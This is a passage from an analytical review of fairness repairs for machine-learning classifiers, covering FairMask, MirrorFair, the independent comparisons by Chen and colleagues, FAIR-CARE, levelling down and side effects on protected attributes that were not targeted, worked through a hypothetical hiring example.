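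Across ten tasks, CFSA beat the trade-off baseline in 85% of cases, compared with 77% for MAAT and 76% for reweighing. It significantly reduced accuracy in 22.3% of scenarios, compared with 17.2% for MAAT. In an experiment on the data step alone, removing the high-scoring records lowered SPD on every dataset, by as much as 98% on law-school data. But that experiment has no reported accuracy figures, and its baseline was the untouched data instead of data with the same number of records removed at random. CFSA's lead over MAAT could therefore come from the ranking, the relabelling or the synthetic records.

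The preprint also contradicts itself about how to weight the two models. Its introduction recommends giving more weight to the model trained for performance, but its results section gives 60% of the weight to the fairness model.

### FairMask: replacing the recorded sex with a guess

*FairMask* (Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) changes the applicant's record and leaves the training data and the model as they are. It trains a second model to predict the protected attribute, such as sex, from the other columns. When somebody applies, FairMask gives the hiring model the predicted sex instead of the real one.

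With degrees as the only other column, FairMask would first add synthetic women until there were as many women as men. Most graduates would then be men, and most people without degrees would be women. FairMask would therefore present every graduate to the deeper tree as a man, and the tree would hire all 400. Changing an applicant's recorded sex could not affect the result, because FairMask guesses sex only from the other columns, but the 25-point gap would remain.

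Peng and colleagues compared FairMask with a crude alternative that randomly shuffles the protected attribute. Averaging their published figures over all nine tasks gives this comparison, in percentages:

| Random forest | SPD | EOD | AOD | Decisions that flip | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 14.4 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| Shuffled attribute | 10.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 65.3 |
| FairMask | 9.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0 | 66.6 |

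Shuffling achieved more than 90% of FairMask's reduction in each of the three gaps, so most of the benefit seems to come from withholding the real attribute rather than from predicting a replacement. Predicting a replacement did preserve the F1 score and eliminate flips. Deleting the column would also eliminate flips, but Peng and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

Peng and colleagues also consider the objection that FairMask merely hides bias. They answer that they measured the gaps using people's real attributes, which does show that the gaps shrank. But a man whose record resembles those of the women in the data will be scored as a woman, and if the model still penalises women, it will penalise him too. They acknowledge that the firm also has to keep collecting the real attributes to retrain the system.

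### MirrorFair: a second model trained on flipped records

MirrorFair keeps the original model and trains a second one, the mirror model, on data in which every record has the opposite value of the protected attribute. Both models then estimate each applicant's chances. How MirrorFair combines the estimates depends on how much they differ across the test records:

| Difference between the two models | Unprivileged people near the cut-off (45% to 55%) | Everyone else |
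|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Favourable decision | Average of the two estimates |
| Roughly constant | Average | Average |
| Irregular | The higher estimate | Average |

On the Adult dataset, with logistic regression and sex as the protected attribute, the original and mirror models' predictions differed consistently by about 17 percentage points. The original model gave one woman a 44% chance of a high income, and the mirror model gave her 62%. The average is 53%, so MirrorFair changed her prediction to high income. One man got 55% from the original model and 38% from the mirror model. These average 46.5%, so MirrorFair changed his prediction from high income to low.

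Flipping every record to train the mirror model only swaps the meanings of "man" and "woman" in the sex column. With logistic regression, the mirror model therefore gives a woman the estimate that the original model would give her male copy. Averaging the two models' estimates amounts to running the original model on both versions of her, much as FairHOME does. Training random forests and neural networks involves chance, and their estimates differed irregularly on every task. For one person in the Compas data, two forests gave estimates of 97% and 16%.

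Xiao and colleagues tested MirrorFair on eight single-attribute tasks with four kinds of model. It beat the trade-off baseline in 93% of cases, while MAAT, the best of the 15 other methods, did so in 88%.

| Method | SPD | AOD | EOD | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorFair | −44.7% | −51.9% | −55.4% | −0.1% |
| MAAT | −37.0% | −43.4% | −42.5% | −0.4% |
| Reweighing | −49.2% | −37.3% | −26.3% | −0.5% |

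MirrorFair was significantly fairer than MAAT in 44% of comparisons and significantly less fair in 16%. It did worst on the German dataset, where it still beat the baseline in 83% to 84% of cases. FairMask beat it in 77% of cases with logistic regression but only 43% with neural networks.

Xiao and colleagues also tested simpler ways of combining the two models. Always averaging beat the baseline in 82% of cases and always using the higher-estimate rule did so in 85%, both lower rates than MAAT's. MirrorFair's lead therefore depends on switching between rules, two of which favour unprivileged people near the cut-off. When the two models barely differ, MirrorFair gives these people a favourable decision without using the mirror model's estimate. Changing a borderline applicant's recorded sex could then change the decision, so MirrorFair can fail the flip test that inspired it.

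The preference for borderline cases probably doesn't fully explain MirrorFair's results. Reject option classification, an older method, also favours unprivileged people near the cut-off, and it beat the baseline in only 54% of cases. But the comparison is not exact, because the older method also takes favourable decisions away from privileged people near the cut-off. A cleaner test would apply MirrorFair's borderline rule to the original model alone.

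### Impossible people and attributes with more than two values

Flipping sex in a table can create impossible people, just as swapping words in text can. If the data include marital role, the flipped records will contain female husbands and male wives. This matters most for MirrorFair, because its second model is trained only on flipped records. Those records include no women listed as wives, so the model's estimates for real wives may be unreliable. Changing marital role along with sex would avoid this problem.

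MirrorFair also reduces each protected attribute to two values, such as White and non-White. Suppose an employer hires 40% of White applicants, 30% of one minority and 10% of another of the same size. Merging the two minorities gives a hiring rate of 20%, which hides the difference between them. Flipping "non-White" to "White" cannot reveal that difference either. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification may introduce new biases.

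Augmentation can handle more values by adding a copy for each, but this requires more data. With four ethnic groups and two sexes, each person has eight versions, so the employer's 1,000 records become 8,000. MirrorFair can instead train a separate mirror model for each attribute. In tests with two attributes, this beat the baseline in 92% of cases, compared with 90% for flipping both attributes at once and 87% for MAAT.

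Age is harder, because it has no opposite value. Researchers usually split it into "young" and "old", which treats people just above and just below the cutoff as opposites and ignores differences within each group. With exact ages, the engineer has to decide whether a 30-year-old's copy should be 40 or 60, and how much work experience to add.

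## How often the repairs work in independent comparisons

The developers of a repair usually test it themselves and report that it beats its rivals. Their scores against Fairea's trade-off baseline look easy to compare:

| Repair | Cases above the baseline | Tasks | Kinds of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorFair | 93% | 8 | 4 |
| MAAT | 92.2% | 7 | 3 |
| Correlation Tuning, second version | 79.9% | 10 | 6 |

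But this table does not show which repair is best, because each team chose its own tasks, models and measures, and those choices affect the score. On Bank, for example, a repair can lose very little accuracy before it drops below the baseline, while on Compas it can lose more. MAAT scored 92.2% in its own developers' tests, 88% in tests by MirrorFair's developers and 77% in tests by CFSA's developers. CFSA scored 85% in that last set of tests, eight points more than MAAT, but a ranking based on each team's score for its own repair would put CFSA below MAAT.

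### Methods that the testers did not invent

In their comprehensive study, Chen and colleagues tested only methods invented by others, although three of the four researchers had helped to create Fairea. The 17 methods they count are 12 distinct ones, three of which come in versions that target different fairness measures. They applied these to eight tasks from the five standard datasets, using logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks. They ran each of the 938 resulting combinations 50 times, with a new random split of the data each time.

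On average, fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases and performance fell significantly in 53%. The fairness result varied by measure, with SPD improving in 59% of cases, EOD in 52%, AOD in 50% and the error rate difference in only 24%. Most of the methods do not aim to reduce the error rate difference, and without it the fairness average would be 54%. Accuracy, the performance measure researchers report most often, fell in 66% of cases.

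These percentages show how often a score changed but don't measure the size of the change. The fall in performance was "large" in 42% of cases, where "large" means at least 0.8 times the typical variation between runs. Adult's test set has about 13,600 people, so chance would typically move accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points from one run to the next. A fall of a quarter of a point could therefore count as large.

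Chen and colleagues planned to use Fairea's baseline with all four fairness measures, but it did not work for the error rate difference. For example, the error rates of the employer's 81.6% accurate model differ by four points between men and women. Rejecting everyone would be wrong for about 40% of the men and 20% of the women, so overwriting decisions would increase the difference instead of removing it.

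With the other three measures, a quarter of all runs made both fairness and performance worse. Reweighing had the best record, with 77% of its runs either above the baseline or better than the original model on both fairness and performance. That is close to its 80% in tests by MAAT's developers and 76% in tests by CFSA's developers. But 12% of its runs made both worse. The weakest method was a version of calibrated equalised odds, which changes some of a trained model's decisions to even out its error rates. Only 13% of its runs succeeded, and 68% made both fairness and performance worse.

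A repair could succeed on the measure it targeted and fail on another. Reject option classification, which favours unprivileged people near the cut-off, has one version that targets SPD and another that targets AOD. The table shows how often each version worsened both accuracy and the given fairness measure.

| Version | Accuracy and SPD both worse | Accuracy and AOD both worse |
|---|---|---|
| Targets SPD | 1.3% | 22.6% |
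| Targets AOD | 32.0% | 17.3% |

Chen and colleagues also ranked the methods by the size of their advantage over the baseline, and none was best in every scenario. Fairway came first most often, but only in 30% of scenarios, ties included. Reweighing usually helped, but it came first in just 13%. Optimised pre-processing, which makes random changes to features and labels, was best in 77% of scenarios on Compas with sex as the protected attribute, and in none on Adult or German.

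The study also provides an independent test of Fair-SMOTE, whose inventors had reported higher recall and F1 than earlier methods. Its average rank out of 17 was about 10th for recall, level with the two worst methods, and about 9th for F1. It also ranked about 10th on average for SPD, AOD and EOD. The reported advantage did not carry over to these tests, but the two studies used different models and rival methods, so this does not show that the original results were wrong.

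### FAIR-CARE: repairs on health data

In *FAIR-CARE*, Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) tested 12 methods, nine of which Chen and colleagues had also tested, on six kinds of model. They used seven health datasets instead of the standard ones. Some had several protected attributes, so there were 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They counted how many of 11 fairness measures a model satisfied, treating a gap below 0.15 as fair, instead of using Fairea's baseline.

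On most fairness measures, methods that work at the same stage showed no statistically significant difference, and sometimes the unrepaired model scored best. The tests covered few datasets, so they could have missed real differences. The methods that did best on fairness lowered accuracy and F1 by about 10 percentage points on average. The worst losses were 70 points of accuracy with one method and 60 points of F1 with another.

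A repair can make a model satisfy more fairness measures but leave it much worse at predicting the outcome that matters. In one dataset, the models predict which heart-attack patients will die. Optimised pre-processing raised the number of satisfied measures from between four and six, depending on the model, to nine. In the case Criscuolo and colleagues describe, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 94.6%, but the share of deaths the model predicted fell from 96% to 36%. Accuracy stayed high because only 8% of the patients died, so even predicting that everyone would survive would have been 92% accurate.

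Criscuolo and colleagues advise engineers to test the original model first, because it may already be fair enough. Their main example uses records from US diabetes patients, where unrepaired models satisfied at least nine of the 11 measures. They conclude that a model can perform well without being less fair. But the accuracy of these models ranged from 54% to 62%, and always predicting the more common label would have been right 57% of the time. The advice is sensible, but this example only weakly supports it, because models that can barely distinguish between patients will often treat groups alike.

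The two comparisons produced conflicting results for one method, learning fair representations, which replaces each record's features with new ones that hide the protected attribute. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it reduced performance the most, with a large fall in 89% of scenarios. In *FAIR-CARE*, it was the best of the 12 methods at preserving performance. The difference may come from the set-up. After the method did very badly at first, Criscuolo and colleagues gave it a balanced subset of about 1,000 records, kept only the most relevant columns and tuned its main setting. They ran the other methods with default settings wherever possible, so the ranking partly reflects how much help each method received.

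### Ordinary engineering practices as cheap repairs

Some routine model-building steps that engineers already know how to use might also reduce bias. In a pilot of only 45 runs, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, tested eight such practices on five datasets with a random forest. The practices included duplicating or discarding records to balance the labels, filling in missing values, keeping only the most informative columns, and adding noise to the inputs, which the researchers call mutation testing. Fairness changed significantly on all three measures for the German dataset and on none for the Adult dataset.

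*Fairness on a budget, across the board* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's next 5,940 runs. They added more kinds of model, more protected attributes and min-max scaling, which rescales each column to run from 0 to 1. They also tested clustering, in which an algorithm groups people by similarity. Adding noise now gave the most consistent improvements for classifiers, although it had been one of the less effective practices in the pilot. Most of the other results varied with the dataset, model and protected attribute.

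Scaling worked best for clustering because it stops columns with large numbers from dominating. Without scaling, if an employer clusters applicants by salary and years of experience, a difference of £10,000 counts for far more than a difference of ten years. But random forests are made of decision trees, which only compare values with cut-offs, so rescaling a column should not change their decisions. Parziale and colleagues still report that scaling made random forests significantly fairer on Bank and German, so some of their gains may come from chance or from other differences between the runs.

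Adding noise can also shrink a gap simply by making a model worse, which is the problem Fairea's baseline addresses. Parziale and colleagues instead used a cost-effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (performance before − performance after) / (bias after − bias before)

A ratio between −1 and 1 is generally treated as a good balance. But the ratio cannot distinguish a repair that improves both fairness and accuracy from one that worsens both. In the employer's Fairea example, the "win-win" repair lowered SPD from 0.24 to 0.18 and raised accuracy from 81.6% to 82.4%, which gives −0.008 / −0.06, or 0.13. The "lose-lose" repair raised SPD to 0.28 and lowered accuracy to 80.8%, which gives 0.008 / 0.04, or 0.20. Both ratios fall in the recommended range.

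The ratio also becomes huge when bias barely changes, because its denominator is then close to zero. For one model trained on Adult, duplicating records produced an average ratio of −158.8. Parziale and colleagues advise readers to look at the separate changes in fairness and performance as well. These practices are easy enough for an engineer to try, but the two studies give little basis for choosing one in advance.

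### How the choice of test records changes the result

Suppose the employer compares men and women only when they have the same education. It matches each of the 100 female graduates with a male graduate and each of the 300 other women with a man who has no degree. It leaves out the remaining 200 men.

| Model | Gap among all applicants | Gap among matched applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow tree | 25 points | 0 points |
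| Deeper tree | 50 points | 25 points |

Matching changes the people in the test but not the models. It removes the part of the gap that comes from men being more likely to have degrees and leaves the part that comes from the deeper tree's use of sex. Which gap matters depends on whether the employer accepts the difference in degrees as a reason for hiring more men.

Exact matches are rare when records have many columns. Statisticians therefore often match people on a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with a given record belongs to a particular group. In the employer's data, the probability of being a woman is 25% for a graduate and 50% for a non-graduate.

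Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied matching to fairness tests in *Whence Is A Model Fair?*. They argue that future applicants may not share the biases in a random test set. In the Adult dataset, they could match 19% of the test records. The scores in this table are percentages or percentage points.

| Test records | Accuracy | SPD | EOD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, gap by sex | 83 | 19 | 23 | 8 |
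| Matched by sex | 91 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All, gap by race | 83 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Matched by race | 89 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that matching can find the people whom a model treats without bias, but their published algorithm does not seem to calculate a true propensity score. It trains the scoring model on outcome labels instead of group membership, so it pairs people with similar predicted outcomes. That alone could explain why SPD fell to zero on all eight tasks.

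The employer could get the same result from its 81.6% accurate model, which hires 264 of the 600 men and 80 of the 400 women. It could pair each hired woman with a hired man and each rejected woman with a rejected man. Among the 800 people in these pairs, the employer hires 20% of each sex and SPD is zero, but across all 1,000 applicants the model still hires men at more than twice the rate of women.

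Peng and colleagues also tried discarding test records until both groups and both labels were equally common. On Bank, this made EOD almost five times as large. If the discarding was random, it should not have changed either group's true positive rate on average, so much of the increase was probably chance. The smallest subgroup may have had few people left, in which case a handful of decisions could change EOD a lot.

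FairMatch, a repair based on this matching, leaves the decisions about matched people unchanged and sets separate cut-offs for the unmatched people in each group. Peng and colleagues report that it usually equals or beats the other methods. On SPD, though, exponentiated gradient reduction, an older method that trains a model under a fairness constraint, did better than FairMatch in eight of their 16 comparisons and worse in five.

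They also tested MAAT, which reduced SPD and EOD in 13 of the 16 comparisons each, but reduced AOD in only five and increased it in seven. On Compas, with a model made of many small decision trees, AOD rose from 4 to 14 points for sex and from 3 to 13 for race. Their version of AOD lets opposite gaps cancel out, so some of the original models may have looked fairer than they were.

Their figures for MAAT's performance are inconsistent. On the German dataset, where 70% of people have good credit, a precision of 66% (the share of favourable predictions that are right) and a recall of 70% would mean an accuracy of about 54%, but they report 75%. They probably averaged precision and recall over both labels for MAAT but not for the other methods. This could explain why MAAT appears to perform much better than the other methods on some datasets.

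### New applicants and systems in use

The comparisons provide less independent evidence than a reader might expect from their number, because they share so much data. Chen and colleagues, Parziale and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues all used the Adult, Compas, German and Bank datasets. Many of the repairs' inventors also developed their methods on these datasets, so a method may work better on them than on an employer's records. *FAIR-CARE* avoids this problem, but its results may not apply outside health care.

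All four teams also tested their models on randomly chosen parts of the same datasets. Repeating a random split 50 times reduces the effect of one lucky split, but it reuses the same people, so it cannot show what happens when the applicants change.

Suppose the employer repairs the shallow tree by also hiring a third of the women without degrees, so that half the men and half the women are hired. Next year, half the female applicants have degrees instead of a quarter. The same rule now hires two-thirds of the women, which creates a 17-point gap in their favor. Tests on random splits of the old records would not reveal this problem, because every split would have about the same share of female graduates. Peng and colleagues cite research in which models that looked fair in testing became unfair after the population, or the relationships between its features, changed.

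None of the four teams measured a repair's effect in a system that was making real decisions. Chen and colleagues wanted to test deployed software but could not, because its owners seldom release the code or data, for privacy and legal reasons. They used standard models instead, citing a UK government review which found that most banks use logistic regression and random forests for decisions such as credit scoring. The models are therefore realistic, but the study does not show how people use their predictions. If the employer's managers can overrule the model, narrowing the gap in its recommendations may not narrow the gap in hiring.

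## Who gains and who loses when a disparity is reduced

An employer can close a hiring gap between men and women by hiring more women, fewer men, or both. Suppose it uses a model that is 81.6% accurate to hire 80% of qualified men but 60% of qualified women, and 20% of unqualified men but 10% of unqualified women. Each of the invented repairs below makes the rates for men and women equal among both qualified and unqualified applicants, so EOD and AOD fall to zero.

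| Repair | Men hired | Women hired | SPD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 264 | 80 | 0.24 | 81.6% |
| Raise the women's rates to the men's | 264 | 128 | 0.12 | 80.0% |
| Lower the men's rates to the women's | 180 | 80 | 0.10 | 80.4% |
| Meet halfway | 222 | 104 | 0.11 | 80.2% |

Fairea rates all three options "good". An engineer comparing their scores would lower the men's rates, because that gives the smallest SPD and the highest accuracy. But it also takes jobs from 84 men, 48 of them qualified, without giving any more jobs to women.

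### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to describe a repair that makes the better-off group worse off only to shrink the gap. Their example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers could move the least certain "low risk" Black patients to "high risk", which would catch more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans. At some point, moving more patients would make the system too inaccurate. If a gap remained, the developers could still close it by moving some white patients to "low risk". Doctors would then miss more cancers in white patients, and no Black patient would benefit.

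This can happen because a requirement for equal rates does not set how high the rates should be. Engineers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least. Rejecting a man with a 52% chance of being qualified reduces accuracy only slightly, as does hiring a woman with a 48% chance. Once the borderline women are hired, the next woman might have a 35% chance, so rejecting another borderline man reduces accuracy less than hiring her would. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that, if a model's probabilities are reliable, the most accurate way to equalise the rates is to lower the advantaged group's rate while raising the disadvantaged group's.

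They propose minimum rates instead. The employer could require its model to select at least 80% of the qualified people of each sex, and only the repair that raises the women's rates would meet that requirement. Meeting minimum rates usually reduces accuracy more, because it requires changing decisions the model made with higher confidence.

The case against levelling down is strongest when one group's loss does nothing for the other, as in the cancer example. Hiring is often different, because an employer with a fixed number of vacancies cannot hire 48 more women without turning away 48 other people.

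### What eight repairs did to each group

Some repairs of image classifiers have made every group worse off. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The methods narrowed the gap between groups, but accuracy fell for all of them, most of all for the groups that had done best. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the size of the networks. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so a method has hardly any gap to correct during training. The gap appears on new images, and anything that makes the network worse can shrink it. The researchers did improve accuracy for the worst-off group by generating extra training images of its members.

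Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, similarly found that apparent gains in fairness across groups defined by several attributes came from worse results for the best-off group, not better results for the worst-off.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen and colleagues checked whether repairs do the same on tables of personal records. They tested eight repairs on 44 tasks from the five standard datasets and four kinds of model. Of these, 32 had one protected attribute and 12 had two. They ran each test 20 times and measured every group's selection rate (the share of its members who get the favourable decision) and true positive rate. The table counts statistically significant changes in the 32 single-attribute tasks.

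| Repair | Privileged selection rate fell | Unprivileged selection rate rose | Privileged true positive rate fell | Unprivileged true positive rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 14 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Reweighing | 22 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Equalised odds processing | 17 | 22 | 19 | 14 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 20 | 24 | 21 | 21 |
| LTDD | 15 | 17 | 14 | 16 |
| MAAT | 19 | 21 | 16 | 19 |
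| FairMask | 11 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| MirrorFair | 15 | 28 | 13 | 28 |
| All eight, out of 256 | 133 | 164 | 130 | 142 |

Changes in the opposite direction were rare. The privileged group's selection rate rose in 7% of the tests, and the unprivileged group's fell in 3%. Repairs that narrowed the gap more also tended to cause larger drops in the privileged group's selection rate and larger rises in the unprivileged group's.

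Privileged groups' losses did not have to equal unprivileged groups' gains, although Chen and colleagues call the trade-off zero-sum. Before any repair, the average selection rates were 48.9% for privileged groups and 34.8% for unprivileged ones. Reweighing lowered the privileged rate by 4.3 percentage points and raised the unprivileged rate by 3.6. Fair-SMOTE lowered the privileged rate by only 2.6 points and raised the unprivileged rate by 4.9. MirrorFair raised the unprivileged group's rate in 28 tasks and lowered the privileged group's in 15, so in at least 13 tasks the unprivileged group gained without a significant loss for the privileged group.

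The unprivileged group's false positive rate also rose in 61% of the tests. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit, since more people get the favourable decision. That is reasonable when the decision is to offer a job interview, but less so when it is to grant a loan the borrower cannot repay.

Chen and colleagues explain the contrast with image studies by noting that their models still made errors on 9% of the training records, so the repairs had something to correct. The repairs also changed the groups' rates in the same directions on the training and test data. The contrast may also come partly from the measures used, because Zietlow and colleagues looked mainly at each group's accuracy, which can fall while its selection rate rises. When the employer hires 48 more women, 16 of them qualified and 32 not, accuracy for women drops from 84% to 80%.

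Levelling down can also happen with tables. *When mitigating bias is unfair* reports how often several repaired models predicted a high income on the Adult dataset:

| Model | Men | Women | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 27.9% | 8.8% | 84.5% |
| Learning fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% | 81.7% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% | 83.2% |
| Reject option classification | 9.3% | 8.8% | 82.3% |

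Reject option classification closed almost the whole gap by cutting the men's rate to a third, while the women's rate did not change. The method normally also gives favourable decisions to unprivileged people near the cut-off, but this version seems to have left out that step.

### Repairing decisions for the unprivileged group only

Chen and colleagues then applied MirrorFair only to decisions about the unprivileged group. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair, this gave the privileged group a higher selection rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and a lower one in one task. The unprivileged group's selection rate did not differ significantly in 31 tasks, and accuracy did not differ significantly in 28. But the gap between the groups' selection rates (SPD) was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one.

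They also tried a cruder repair, which lowers the cut-off for the unprivileged group until its selection rate matches the privileged group's. This had a better SPD than MirrorFair in 19 tasks, but lower accuracy in 24 and a worse EOD in 21.

Applying MirrorFair to one group raised the overall selection rate by an average of 0.033, compared with 0.023 for ordinary MirrorFair. Chen and colleagues call the 0.01 difference marginal. But an employer switching from an unrepaired model would face the whole 0.033 rise, which is 33 extra hires per 1,000 applicants. This employer's model selects 344 per 1,000, so the employer would need almost 10% more jobs. (With two protected attributes, the rise was 0.081.) If the firm has only 344 vacancies, it has to turn someone else away for each extra woman it hires, and the trade-off between groups returns. A bank can approve more loans, but it has to fund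 them and absorb any defaults.

The one-sided repair can also leave direct discrimination in place. Suppose the original model gives a man a 56% chance and a woman with the same record 40%. Ordinary MirrorFair would average the two estimates and give both 48%, so the firm would reject both. If the firm repairs only women's scores, she gets 48% and is rejected, while he keeps his 56% and gets the job. Using a different procedure for each sex may also violate discrimination law.

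### Attributes that nobody repaired

A repair meant to reduce bias by sex can also change the gap between races. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen and colleagues applied 11 repairs to one attribute at a time and measured bias on the other. Bias on the other attribute grew in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% with Fair-SMOTE, the worst of the 11 by this measure.

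The average overstates the harm, because even a repair with no side effects would slightly widen the gap about half the time by chance. Large, statistically significant increases occurred in 29.1% of scenarios. The share ranged by method from 2.5% for reweighing and 4.2% for MAAT to 63.3% for Fair-SMOTE and 68.3% for reject option classification.

Reject option classification does badly because of who is near the cut-off. When it targets sex, many of the borderline people are non-white men and white women, who each belong to one privileged group and one unprivileged group. The method takes favourable decisions from the men and gives them to the women. With four subgroups of equal size, the result might look like this:

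| | White men | Non-white men | White women | Non-white women | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 20 points | 10 points |
| After | 50% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10 points | 20 points |

The repair halves the gap between the sexes and doubles the gap between the races. Non-white women, who had the lowest rate, gain nothing.

Chen and colleagues suggest that side effects are smaller when the two privileged groups overlap more, since helping one unprivileged group then tends to help the other. Their evidence is weak, because the correlations between attributes in their datasets were all close to zero, and two health-care datasets with nearly identical correlations had quite different results. But *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites another study in which side effects also depended mainly on how the attributes were correlated.

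Newer repairs may have smaller side effects. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, LTDD and Correlation Tuning had almost no effect on the untargeted attribute, unlike Fair-SMOTE. FairMask and MirrorFair also changed bias on that attribute by less than 5% on average, but FairGenerate, which creates synthetic records as Fair-SMOTE does, raised the attribute's SPD by 110.5%. An average change near zero can still result from increases on some tasks and decreases on others.

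The problem also occurs in image generators and language models. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) tested a repair for an image generator on prompts about 26 occupations, and 29.4% of the repairs reduced diversity on another attribute. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) used a score that combines a model's language ability with its freedom from stereotypes. Repairs aimed at race lowered this score by 1.70 points on race and by 3.20 points on professions.

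Reducing a disparity can harm groups that nobody has thought to measure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of salaries that are lower both for women and for people who care for children. A correction based only on gender can disadvantage men who care for children.

### People defined by two attributes

An engineer can avoid some of these side effects by repairing both attributes together. In the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, doing so reduced accuracy by an average of 2.4%, only slightly more than the 2.1% for one attribute. The loss in F1 score roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%. The results for fairness varied far more. Reweighing cut the difference between the highest and lowest subgroups' selection rates by 20.0%, while reject option classification increased it by 80.2%.

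Xiao and colleagues tested some of the same repairs on similar data. The first version of Correlation Tuning cut this difference by 50.3%, MirrorFair by 44.8% and FairMask by 21.3%, which is close to FairMask's 22.2% in the earlier study.

These figures do not show which subgroup's rate changed, but *Software Fairness Dilemma* does. Chen and colleagues ranked the four subgroups in each two-attribute task by how often their members had the favourable label. They tested seven repairs on 12 tasks, for a total of 84 tests.

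| Subgroup | Selection rate rose | Selection rate fell | True positive rate rose | True positive rate fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favoured | 15 | 41 | 16 | 39 |
| Next | 23 | 25 | 19 | 23 |
| Next | 38 | 12 | 35 | 12 |
| Least favoured | 57 | 4 | 43 | 4 |

The least favoured subgroup usually gained, unlike in the image and text studies. MirrorFair raised that subgroup's selection rate in all 12 tasks, while adversarial debiasing raised it in four and lowered it in three. The second most favoured subgroup's selection rate was about as likely to fall as to rise after a repair.

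### Equal scores, different people

Two repairs can also produce the same results for every group and still choose different people. The employer's model rejects 32 qualified women and 288 unqualified ones. To raise the women's rates to the men's, the employer has to hire 16 of these qualified women and 32 of the unqualified ones. A second repair could lead it to hire the other 16 qualified women and 32 different unqualified ones. Both repairs would score the same on every group measure, but they would have none of the 48 extra women in common. A rejected woman could reasonably ask why the employer chose the repair that left her out.

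*When mitigating bias is unfair* measures how much repairs differ in whose decisions they change, using five datasets and repairs tuned to have similar accuracy and fairness. It divides the number of people whose decision every repair changed by the number whose decision at least one repair changed. This overlap was below 9% on every dataset and below 2% on one set of credit records when the repairs targeted equal selection rates.

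The measure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. On the credit data, one repair changed 0.4% of decisions and another changed 18.4%, so the overlap could be at most about 2%, even if the second repair had made all of the first's changes. The repairs were also only roughly equal in quality, with accuracies from 77% to 83% on Adult.

Retraining the same repair is a cleaner test, because the method stays the same. These are the results for ten runs on Adult:

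| Repair | Decisions changed in an average run | Decisions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs for men and women | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reject option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Learning fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.9% | 0.1% |

With learning fair representations, most of the people affected in one run would not have been affected in at least one other. Repairs that adjust a finished model's decisions were much more stable from run to run. But a stable repair is not necessarily a good one. Reject option classification was the most stable here, and it was also the one that left women's rate on Adult unchanged.

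Disagreement between models is not always severe. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compared models of prisoners' risk of reoffending that had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates. The models agreed on individual prisoners much more often than in the theoretical worst case. They were interpretable models for a single task, so they had less room to differ than five unrelated repair methods.

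A developer can at least find out what a repair does before using it. *When mitigating bias is unfair* recommends checking how many decisions changed, how many people gained or lost, how selection rates changed, who was affected, and whether any subgroup still faces a large gap. On the Adult dataset, the last check showed that the repaired models had nearly equal selection rates for men and women overall, but among people under 26, one sex's rate was generally less than half the other's.

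Averaging several repaired models can make decisions depend less on the luck of one training run. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites research in which ensembles reduced arbitrariness while preserving fairness. The developer could also have a person review the cases on which the models disagree. Many of these will be borderline, because most repairs mainly change decisions the original model was unsure about.

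The recidivism study suggests giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, so that nobody is worse off because of which model the authorities happened to pick. This approach is harder to apply in hiring. If the employer hired every woman selected under either of its two repairs, it would need 96 extra jobs instead of 48. It would also hire every qualified woman but only 80% of qualified men, creating a new 20-point gap.

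## Whether unfairness is a defect, and what software teams do about it

A team that treats unfairness as a defect, rather than as a general complaint that the software is biased, can handle it with routines it already has. It can write a requirement, test the software against it before each release and make a named engineer responsible for fixing any failure.

In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao and colleagues argue that unfairness is a quality failure, although they say software engineers usually regard fairness as an ethical duty. Measures such as EOD compare how well a program performs for different users, and performance and consistency are already part of the quality models that engineers have used since the 1970s. They give the example of FairMask, which improved predictions of reoffending for Black defendants. They say this would make it easier to use the same software in mostly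 Black areas without training a new system. On this view, even a firm that cares only about quality has a reason to repair unfair software.

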